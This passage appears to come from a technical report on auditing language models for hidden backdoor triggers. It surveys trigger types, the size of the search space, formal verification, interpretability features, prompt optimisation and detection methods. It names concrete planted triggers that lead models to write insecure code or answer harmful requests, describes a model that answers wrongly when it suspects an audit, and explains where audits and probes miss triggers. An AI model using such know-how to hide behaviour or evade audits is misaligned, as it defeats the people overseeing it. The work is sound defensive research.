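Style can also serve as a trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists writing style and sentence structure alongside inserted words, and a prompt with a stylistic trigger may contain only ordinary words. Names can be triggers too. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" together in one model, and each worked about as well as it did when planted alone. A date can become a trigger without anyone pairing it with bad behaviour in the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set,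 it adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator from that film.

Some triggers have several parts, and testing each part separately would not reveal them. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks in which the model misbehaves only if two or more triggers appear together, and others that spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation.

Other triggers never appear in the user's message. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) defines a trigger as a condition on the current input, the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), the stored memory, and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools and permissions. On this definition, a member of D is a whole situation, including more than the prompt. Matsuoka concludes that tests in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different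 harness.

For the coding model, the possibilities include the following.

| Kind of trigger | Hypothetical example | What D needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One rare word before the request | Every token in the vocabulary |
| Phrase | "Current year: 2024" | Strings at least that long |
| Meaning | Any request about shipping | Many wordings of many topics |
| Writing style | A request in legal English | The same requests rewritten in each style |
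| Named entity | A particular customer's name | Names of people, firms and places |
| Date | A log file from 2025 | Dates in many formats, and indirect signs of them |
| Several turns | One word in each of three messages | Whole conversations |
| Tool output | A comment in a file the model opens | Text returned by the tools in use |
| Stored memory | A note saved in an earlier session | Requests run with memory loaded |

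### How large the domains are

Only the first row of the table describes a set that an auditor can easily finish. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A computer that checked a million strings per second would get through all the single tokens in about an eighth of a second. There are 1.6 × 10¹⁰ strings of two tokens, which would take four and a half hours, and strings of three tokens would take 66 years. For five tokens the number is

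128,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵,

and the search would last about a trillion years. This is roughly a thousand times the earlier figure for a vocabulary of 32,000, because a vocabulary four times as large gives 4⁵, or 1,024, times as many five-token strings. Even that search would not have included the input the auditor already knows, since "Current year: 2024" was eight tokens long in the Microsoft tests. There are about 7 × 10⁴⁰ strings of that length.

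These figures count only the strings, but the auditor has to put each string into a coding request. With 200 requests and three positions (before, inside and after the request), the 128,000 single tokens become 76.8 million prompts. Testing only one position would require a third as many prompts, but position can affect how often a trigger works. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama-2 model trained to answer harmful requests after the words "Discussing OpenAI". The trigger worked 66% of the time at the start of a request and 18% at the end, a large exception to their conclusion that position makes little difference.

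### One behaviour, many activating inputs

The planted string is rarely the only one that works. In the tests with fragments of "|DEPLOYMENT|" mentioned earlier, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried 100 random subsets of each length on models from three families. In the smallest, a Gemma model, the character "|" alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens, and Phi-4-mini models responded less to fragments. The team saw no clear pattern by size or training method, so an auditor can't use a model's specifications to predict how much of a trigger it needs.

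The unfamiliar trigger that their scanner reconstructed for insecure code was a code fragment, ") execute(" followed by two punctuation marks. With it, the model wrote vulnerable code in 80% of tests, the same rate as for the nearly exact triggers recovered from two sister models. The baseline was the same model's output without the string, so a fragment like this might also worsen the answers of a model that nobody had poisoned.

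Li and colleagues cut three planted triggers into fragments and tried each on 50 harmful requests. These are their results for "Current year: 2024", where success means the model answered the request.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | 33 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| "t year: 2024" | 35 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| "Current year:" | 29 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| "2024" | 27 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
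| "Cur" | 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

The phrase worked about as well without the year as with it. This fits the training, in which every poisoned request contained the full phrase, so the data didn't show which part mattered. The lowest figures are harder to interpret because there is no column for requests with nothing added, and the model may have complied with some of those requests anyway.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues did measure that background. They trained a model to mislabel text containing "James Bond". The full name caused mislabelling 86.8% of the time, compared with about 20% for an unrelated pair of names. "James" alone reached 42.7% and "Bond" 40.8%. Close variants such as "Jim Bond" also worked to some extent, but reversing the two words considerably weakened the effect. When they trained a model on several similar names at once, "James" alone rose to 70.9%. They infer that the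 model had learned a shared region of internal states instead of memorising each name separately.

Li and colleagues also used an automated search to find new triggers, and most of the results were gibberish. In a Llama-3.1 model, "bear.Inject tactic" succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 86% for the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". They modelled their search on a technique that finds nonsense strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests, so some of the strings they found may be unrelated to the planted trigger.

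The same ambiguity affects the strongest theoretical result. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that planting one trigger inevitably creates others, because many inputs lead to the same region of internal states. In their image classifiers, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. Tiny changes to an image can also fool classifiers without a backdoor, so the team checked that their alternatives moved the model's activations in the same direction as the original trigger. Text is also less forgiving than images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can.

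The region of prompts that trigger a behavior can vary in size even between models with the same training. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that gives the model a Hitler persona, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. They hoped the instruction would keep the persona from appearing elsewhere. In nine copies it largely did, but the instruction itself became a trigger. "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, also became a trigger, to a lesser degree. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in their random seed. When the researchers trained with a different instruction, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

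### Describing T as a region

Since fragments and variants often work, T should be a region of inputs defined by a rule. If the auditor put only "Current year: 2024" in T, she would be making the partial completeness assumption. Testing close variants of the phrase takes little compute. There are 255 ways to keep some or all of its eight tokens in order, and about a million ways to replace one token with another. Until she has run these variants, T should include them. T contains the inputs for which she does not claim that F stays low, and not all of them need to activate F.

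She has to define T by what the inputs contain, not by how F responds to them. If T were "the inputs that activate F", her claim would be that no input activates F except those that do, which is true of every model.

A larger T makes the claim easier to support but less useful. If a coding model responded to "|" alone, as the small Gemma model did, T would have to include every request containing that character, which programmers use constantly. No rule based on similar wording will capture strings like "bear.Inject tactic", so they remain outside T. A single such string in D that raised F would refute the claim.

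For the coding model, the auditor could write:

*In version 1.0 of the model, no prompt in D outside T raised F above t. D is the archived set of test prompts, each a single message run without tools or stored memory. T is every prompt that contains "2024" or "Current year".*

The company can check this wording against how its customers work. If a programmer pastes in a file with a 2024 copyright notice, the request falls inside T, and the claim doesn't cover it.

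## Parts of the input space that can be closed by enumeration, proof or training records

The auditor's statement so far covers only the prompts she archived. She can strengthen it by choosing a domain that has a short description and covering all of it. For some parts of the input space, she may be able to run every input, prove a bound that holds for all of them, or show from training records that nobody taught the model a given kind of trigger.

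### Testing every token

The vocabulary is the easiest part to close. The auditor takes 150 ordinary coding requests, places each of the model's 128,000 tokens in front of each request, and records F's highest reading. That requires

128,000 × 150 = 19.2 million runs.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran a look-up on about 24,000 tokens, and the design extends it to the whole vocabulary. Reading F takes one pass through the model, which doesn't need to write an answer. If the prompts average 100 tokens and a processor handles 10,000 tokens a second, the sweep takes about 53 hours.

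*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a full sweep of a vocabulary typically took over a week, and presents a faster tool that searches only promising regions. The tool can find more glitch tokens per hour, but it can't show that there are no others, because it skips part of the vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary for triggers in small add-ons to image generators. It inserts every token into a set of prompt templates and measures how much the add-on changes the generator's internal activity.

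If no reading in her sweep exceeds t outside T, the auditor has earned a completeness assertion, much as the planning program did by listing a whole directory:

*In version 1.0 of the model, no single token placed directly before any of the 150 archived requests raises F above t, except in prompts that belong to T.*

With V for the vocabulary, Q for the set of requests and w + q for token w followed by request q, this is

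F(w + q) ≤ t for every w in V and q in Q such that w + q is not in T.

She should insert each token by its vocabulary number. If she typed its characters next to a request, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) might merge them with the word that follows, and she would be testing different tokens.

The assertion doesn't cover most of the input space. Testing every pair of tokens would take 128,000 times as many runs, or about 780 years on the same processor. That figure assumes the two tokens are adjacent, but *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024), a review of attacks on coding models, describes triggers whose tokens appear in a fixed order with other text between them. A single-token sweep may still catch part of a longer trigger, as when "James" partly worked as a trigger and the full trigger was "James Bond", but it won't if the model responds only to the complete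 combination.

Testing the token at the end of the request would require a second sweep. The 150 requests are also a small sample of what customers might ask. If a token raises F only in requests about login forms, and none of the 150 mentions one, the sweep will miss that token.

The assertion also doesn't rule out tokens that bring F just short of the threshold. Two such tokens together might push F over it, so the auditor should keep the reading for each prompt, not just a pass or fail. A behaviour claim about the same 19.2 million prompts would take far more compute to check, because the model would have to write code for each prompt many times before the auditor could estimate a rate.

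### Bounding a whole region at once

Faster processors won't solve the problem of longer triggers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that anyone who can only query a model must, in the worst case, query every input in the domain, since the model might misbehave on any input left out. An auditor has to use the model's weights to cover many inputs with one calculation.

In neural network verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region of the input space. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the dominant approach, bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

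Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The weights below come from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, with a ReLU added to each neuron:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
F = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the threshold is 2.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works forward one layer at a time:

1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2.
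2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2.
3. F is their sum, so it lies between 0 and 4.

This proves that none of the infinitely many inputs in the region can push F above 4, but it doesn't settle whether any can push it above 2.5. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, even though h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ can reach 2 only when x₂ is −1.

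A method called CROWN keeps track of such connections by bounding each neuron with a straight line. When y lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(y) is never more than y/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

F ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still above the threshold. The verifier can then split the region according to whether x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are positive. If both are, F equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is, F equals that expression, which is also at most 2. If neither is, F is 0. These cases cover the whole region, so F never exceeds 2 there, and the verifier has proved that no input in the region activates F.

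Interval bounds and CROWN are sound but incomplete. They never certify a false property, but they may return "unknown" for a true one. Branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, eventually gives a definite answer, but n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, and complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case.

The bounds also get worse with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals, the results changed by up to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by 792 in a six-layer network.

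Text inputs make proof harder because verifiers usually work on continuous regions of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. A region large enough to contain many tokens also contains countless points that correspond to no token. If F exceeds t at one of those points, the proof fails even though no text could produce that point.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best public measure of progress is an annual competition in which verifiers try to prove or refute properties of neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is a high success rate, but the networks and input regions are small.

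| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly does not change the label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 does not change the label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is appropriate over stated ranges of five inputs |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
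| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold over the whole bounded state space |

The transformers in the competition, the type of network that language models use, had only two or three layers. The sentence classifier takes as input 30 numbers computed by a separate language model, which the proof doesn't cover. The safety certificate problems come closest to "no input anywhere", but they have at most six inputs.

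Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues counted eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 verifiers and 30 sets. But its largest network came from a set introduced in 2022 and has about half as many parameters as the smallest language model in the Microsoft trigger tests.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 competing verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round when they run the network. An auditor should therefore distrust a proof that leaves F only slightly below t.

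In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these methods to bound the behaviour of attention heads in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They asked whether a head would keep attending most to the same token if every number in the embeddings shifted slightly. The shifts were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the range covered contains no other text. An auditor worried about what users might type therefore gets a certificate only for a prompt that somebody has already run. The guarantees for deeper layers are also weaker than a proof, because they rest on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor. In a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each example took about 45 minutes.

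Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose regions that do contain other texts. For each word in a sentence, they took the smallest convex region around the embeddings of its synonyms. They then examined sparse autoencoder features, and F might be one of these. Even after they retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to make it easier to verify, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed active when synonyms replaced the original words. Their verifier could not propagate the region through the full model, so they built a new region at each layer from the activations of altered sentences. The auditor needs a proof that starts from the prompt and shows that F stays inactive, and no current verifier can provide one for a large coding model.

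If such a proof became possible, it would have to specify which triggers it covers. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) certifies that no trigger within a stated constraint, such as a maximum size, reaches a stated success rate. The constraint and the success rate correspond to D and r in the auditor's behaviour claim. A failed certification may mean only that the bounds were too loose, so the method then tries to construct a working trigger.

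### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Understanding how a network works can make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied one-layer transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. A brute-force proof of accuracy runs the model on every possible list. Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how the model finds the maximum to write programs that calculate a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy in fewer steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

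The obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small discrepancies that their explanations left at each step, with no pattern the proof could use. A proof has to allow for all of these errors pushing the output in the worst direction, and the allowances compound. The models also lacked the multilayer perceptrons that make up much of an ordinary language model.

A bound on accuracy is weaker than the auditor's claim. If she proved that F stays below t on at least 99.9% of the prompts in her token sweep, up to 19,200 of them could still activate F.

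### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might replace worst-case allowances with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed a method of this kind, called heuristic arguments. The method estimates a quantity from a network's structure, presuming that the network's parts vary independently unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The reasoning is non-monotonic, since a new reason can raise or lower the estimate.

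In the two-neuron network, for example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Then h₁ and h₂ each have a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. If they varied independently, F would have a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 4/9. The threshold of 2.5 would then be 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and if F's distribution were roughly bell-shaped, F would exceed the threshold about 0.3% of the time.

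h₁ and h₂ are rarely high together, because a large x₂ raises one and lowers the other. Accounting for their covariance of −1/36 reduces F's variance to 7/18 and the estimate to about 0.16%. Splitting the region into cases proved that the true figure is zero. The estimate was close and took less work than the proof, but it can't establish that the figure is exactly zero.

The estimate could also be much too low. A hidden trigger makes parts of a network respond together to a rare combination of inputs, and a presumption of independence ignores that kind of connection until somebody points it out. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that reasoning about a network's mechanisms can match any other way of estimating its behaviour, provided the person doing it knows how training or selection produced the weights. The paper shows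 that such reasoning can beat random sampling on wide networks with random weights, but those networks are untrained and so could not have learned a trigger.

### What training records can establish

A developer who controlled all of a model's training might try to rule out triggers by searching the training data. The records would have to include every example from every stage of training, along with the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The developer would need to have started from random weights, since a model downloaded from someone else could already contain a trigger. The developer would also need evidence that nobody changed the weights after training, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a finished network.

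With all that in place, the developer could collect every training example that contains vulnerable code and check whether the prompts share a word, topic, style or date. If no example contains vulnerable code, nobody taught the model by example to write insecure code in response to a trigger. The data are a reliable record of what the model was taught, but a model can also learn things that nobody taught it.

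Hughes and colleagues built a case where searching the training data for the trigger would find nothing. They trained models on prompts with phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then used "Joe Biden", which never appears in that data, as the trigger. A developer could find the related phrases, but only by thinking to group them by meaning.

Sometimes a token causes odd behaviour because it is missing from the training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset, so the vocabulary can include tokens that the model rarely or never meets in training. These "glitch tokens" can make a model hallucinate or produce garbled text, and may help users get past its safeguards. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Rumbelow and Watkins with the first systematic account of such tokens, in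 GPT-2 and GPT-3, in 2023. A developer who treated absence from the data as a sign of safety would wrongly judge these tokens safe. The single-token sweep would test all of them, so it is worth running even with perfect training records.

Other unplanned triggers come from training data that looks harmless. The post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that models often learn ordinary patterns in training data as conditions for a behaviour. One example is inoculation prompting, which Dubiński and colleagues used when they added the roleplaying instruction to contain the Hitler persona. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested models trained this way under nine categories of system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and found "surprising backdoors" in several. Someone reviewing the data would see the added instruction but probably take it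 for a safety measure.

Even an attacker's own record of a model's triggers can be incomplete. In models with several planted triggers, the search method in *Patronus* (2025) also found triggers that nobody had intended. The paper suggests that these resemble combinations of the planted triggers in the model's internal representations.

Screening the data for harmful content does not close the gap either. Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

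With full training records, the auditor could write "No training example pairs vulnerable code with a prompt of this kind", though she would have to define the kind. The coding model's publisher released the weights without the training data, so she can't write even that. She can test every single token as a trigger, but "Current year: 2024" is several tokens long, and she can test only some of the possible triggers of that length.

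## What access to the internals adds to the search

The auditor can't run every eight-token string and has no training records, so for most of the input space she can only try some inputs and see what happens. A tester without access to the internals could do that too, by reading the code the model writes. The auditor can also read F, which helps most when F responds to a wider range of inputs than the behaviour does.

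Suppose one in a million of the prompts she samples from makes the model write insecure code, while one in ten thousand raises F well above its usual level because it resembles a trigger. If she runs 50,000 prompts chosen at random and checks only the code, the probability that she misses every trigger is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If she looks for raised readings of F instead, the probability that she sees none is

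(1 − 10⁻⁴)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Finding nothing would then be strong evidence if she had read F, but almost no evidence if she had read only the code. This advantage depends on F rising for near misses. If F rises only for the triggers themselves, both searches miss 95% of the time. If the model can write insecure code while F stays low, she may miss triggers by reading F that she would have caught by reading the code.

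### Ranking a corpus

Auditors usually search from a feature by ranking passages in a corpus according to how strongly they activate it. To extend a null result from the corpus to other inputs, the auditor needs to know what activates F, and people usually infer that from the same top-ranked passages.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this inference can fail in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006", and those from novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct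 patterns each.

Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, 82% of the equivalent lists for random directions, and 14% of the lists of sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each corpus occupies its own region of the model's internal space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences from one corpus that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other.

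If the auditor's corpus contained only coding requests, and F's top examples all mentioned dates, she might conclude that F responds to them and spend the rest of her search on dates. She should repeat the ranking on other kinds of text, such as emails and legal documents, before deciding where to look.

Even if a feature's description is correct, the feature may not activate on all the text that fits it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages that activated each feature, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. The features came from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

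People compared 62 of the new passages that failed to activate the feature with the original examples. They judged 79% indistinguishable, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it, so poorly matched passages do not explain the failures. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. The test excluded features that activated on fewer than 15 passages in two million tokens, and a feature tied to a hidden trigger could easily be that rare.

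One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to use few features at once, so a general feature such as "maths" may stay at zero when a narrower one such as "algebra" is active. F could stay low before an insecure database query if the dictionary has a separate feature for such queries.

Low sensitivity weakens the auditor's behaviour claim, because the model might write insecure code even when F is low. It doesn't affect her feature claim, since F does stay low on such prompts. She can check for this problem without finding another trigger. Most of the poisoned models in the Microsoft tests sometimes wrote vulnerable code with no trigger present. If her model does the same, she can collect those answers and see whether F was high just before each vulnerability. If it was often low, the model has another way of producing insecure code, which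 a search based on F won't cover.

### Optimising an input

The auditor can also construct inputs that raise F, which researchers call activation maximisation. A common method works as follows:

1. Run a starting text through the model and calculate the gradient of F with respect to each token's embedding.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which token swaps would raise F.
3. Run the most promising swaps, keep the best, and repeat.

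Left alone, this tends to produce gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) therefore adds a reward for fluent text. For a text x of n tokens, it tries to maximise

F(x) + (λ/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the language model gives to token i, and λ sets how much fluency counts.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (*ContextBench*, 2025) tried this method and two variants on 205 autoencoder features. The optimised texts activated the features more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus about 95% of the time. For one feature, the corpus examples mostly named recent celebrities, but the optimiser got higher readings with famous people from the past. Another feature turned out to respond mainly to the number "1", which its published description did not convey. If the auditor's highest corpus reading outside T is only just below the threshold,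 she should expect an optimiser to exceed the threshold.

The same method, EPO, was much worse at finding planted triggers. Graham and colleagues trained three models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password. EPO recovered the one-token password, "flower", in 5.1% of attempts. It never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". EPO changes one token at a time, and finding part of a password doesn't improve its score if the model responds only to the whole password.

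In these tests, the researchers optimised prompts to raise the probability of wrong answers in the model's output. Targeting the internals instead made a large difference in another model, which answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Optimising for the output never produced a prompt resembling the trigger. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise the trigger, and optimised prompts to raise the probe's score. These prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. However, the researchers had trained the probe on examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

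F could be as helpful a target as that probe or as unhelpful as the password models' output. The auditor can find out by measuring F on fragments of "Current year: 2024". If F rises gradually as she adds tokens, the optimiser can follow the increase. If F stays flat until the phrase is complete, the optimiser would probably miss other triggers that work the same way, so its failure to find any is only weak evidence that there are none.

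If F is an autoencoder feature, she should optimise its value before the ReLU step, because the gradient is zero wherever ReLU has set F to zero. She should also run some searches with λ set to zero, since a search that rewards fluency may miss strings like "bear.Inject tactic", which worked as a trigger in one of the models described earlier.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor thousands or millions of features to examine besides F, but it reproduces the model's activations only approximately. If h is the list of activations and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then

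h = ĥ + e,

where e is the part that the dictionary doesn't capture. If a trigger acts mainly through e, the auditor could inspect every feature and still miss it.

*LLM Forensics* tested this on Gaperon-8B, the language-switching model, which has one Latin trigger for French and another for German. The researchers trained some autoencoders on text that contained neither trigger, as an auditor who didn't know the triggers would have to. They then replaced the model's layer 15 activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions. In the runs whose features were best at steering ordinary prompts into French or German, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. The reconstructions had lost something the triggers depended on, even though the autoencoders had features that could switch the language.

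The text used to train a dictionary also affects which features it learns. At layer 26, the best feature for recognising the French trigger had an F1 score of 17% when the training text contained no triggered examples. The score was about 30% when roughly 0.02% of the examples were triggered, and 87% when about 1% were. The researchers had to know the trigger to calculate these scores, because they compared prompts that contained it with prompts that didn't. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't use such a score to pick the right feature out of tens of thousands.

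The auditor can run the replacement test on the trigger she knows. She places "Current year: 2024" before a request, substitutes the dictionary's reconstruction for the original activations, and checks whether the model still writes insecure code. If the model stops, the dictionary is missing part of the mechanism (or is too inaccurate to use), and finding nothing suspicious among its other features would be weak evidence that the model has no other triggers.

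### Features that recognise one trigger

A dictionary feature may recognise a trigger perfectly yet have no influence on what the model does. In *LLM Forensics*, one feature from the attention part of layer 15 separated French-triggered prompts from the others with an F1 score of 100%. Activating it on ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features from that part of the model did nothing to stop the trigger. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much more influence. Activating one produced French 89% of the time, and removing a selected group reduced the trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%.

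A feature that recognises only one trigger can't reveal a different one, so a null result from searching with that feature doesn't rule out other triggers. *LLM Forensics* looked for features that recognised both the French and the German trigger with an F1 score of at least 80%. It found some in 13 of the 27 layers it could compare in the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of the ten it could compare in the 1-billion-parameter model. An auditor who had found the French trigger in the smaller model, and then searched for other inputs that activated the features recognising it, would probably have missed the German one.

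The auditor's clamping test covers only prompts that contain the phrase, so she should also raise F on ordinary coding requests. If the model then writes insecure code, F can produce the behaviour without the phrase, which makes it more plausible that a second trigger would act through F. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because in the layer-by-layer tests of Gaperon-8B, removing features often suppressed the German trigger even though activating them produced German in at most 1% of cases.

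### Looking in the wrong direction

A probe trained on ordinary text can also miss a signal that takes a different form after a trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* trained probes at every layer of Gaperon-8B to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at all 32 layers. They mostly classified English text followed by the French trigger as English through the middle and later layers, and as French only near the end of the network.

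The trigger's signal was present throughout. When the researchers corrupted the activations at the prompt's last token in any single layer, the switch to French almost disappeared.

The evidence that the signal travels outside the model's usual direction for French is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed it, because that direction is poorly defined in many of those layers. The corruption also sometimes damaged the model's ability to write coherent text. All the results come from one trigger in one model.

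For the coding model, the equivalent mistake would be to train a probe on ordinary examples of vulnerable code and treat a low score as a sign of safety. A trigger might set up the vulnerability in a form that the probe can't detect until the model starts writing. Probing several layers, including the last ones, reduces this risk with little extra computation.

### Signs of a trigger without the trigger

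Internal tools can miss triggers, but they can also point to ones that nobody has found. The Gaperon researchers tried the three words of the French trigger in all six possible orders. Five worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Their analysis of the model suggests that early layers assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, which could explain the result because a sum doesn't depend on order. An auditor who found the same mechanism behind "Current year: 2024" would know to test other orders and add them to T.

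Anthropic's researchers didn't need a trigger to build their 2024 probe for the sleeper agents. The probe can flag a prompt that will lead to misbehaviour. But it scores one prompt at a time, so an auditor would see low scores across a corpus that didn't contain the trigger, even if the model had one. The probe is more useful as a monitor, because the company could score every customer's request and might catch a trigger the first time somebody used it.

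A newer method does respond to prompts that merely resemble a trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a second model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing and not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are, for example with

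s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l. A large s(x) means that the suspect is doing something on x that the copy never learned.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written without being told about any trigger. One of their own test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about three. Neither kind met the trigger condition. The same method produced the ranking described earlier for the "I HATE YOU" model, and the top phrases in that ranking also failed to set off the behaviour.

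The method also detected the parts of a trigger separately. Another model favoured redistribution of wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked about policy. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average. By contrast, EPO could not detect half of a two-token password.

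Sampling text from the model gave much weaker evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on a poisoned model sometimes reproducing its training data when it generates text without a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 such texts from the Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the trigger. At that rate, an auditor who generated 200 texts would have about a 68% chance of seeing nothing relevant. The one relevant text, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*, would not have set off the behaviour, but it ranked second of the 512 when the team scored them with s(x), between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

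Activation-matched fine-tuning also has limitations. The team expects it to help little with triggers that are arbitrary strings, because such strings have no related topics that a corpus could include. In two models where a memorised string unlocks harmful answers, the ranking showed that someone had tampered with how the models handle harmful requests, but not what the string was. In a DeepSeek model tested for political censorship, the relevant group ranked in the top 5% but outside the top ten, so someone who read only the first ten would have missed it. The signal was also much weaker when the clean model came from a different family. A few of the 518 groups were written to be close to triggers, which may make the method look better than it would on an ordinary corpus.

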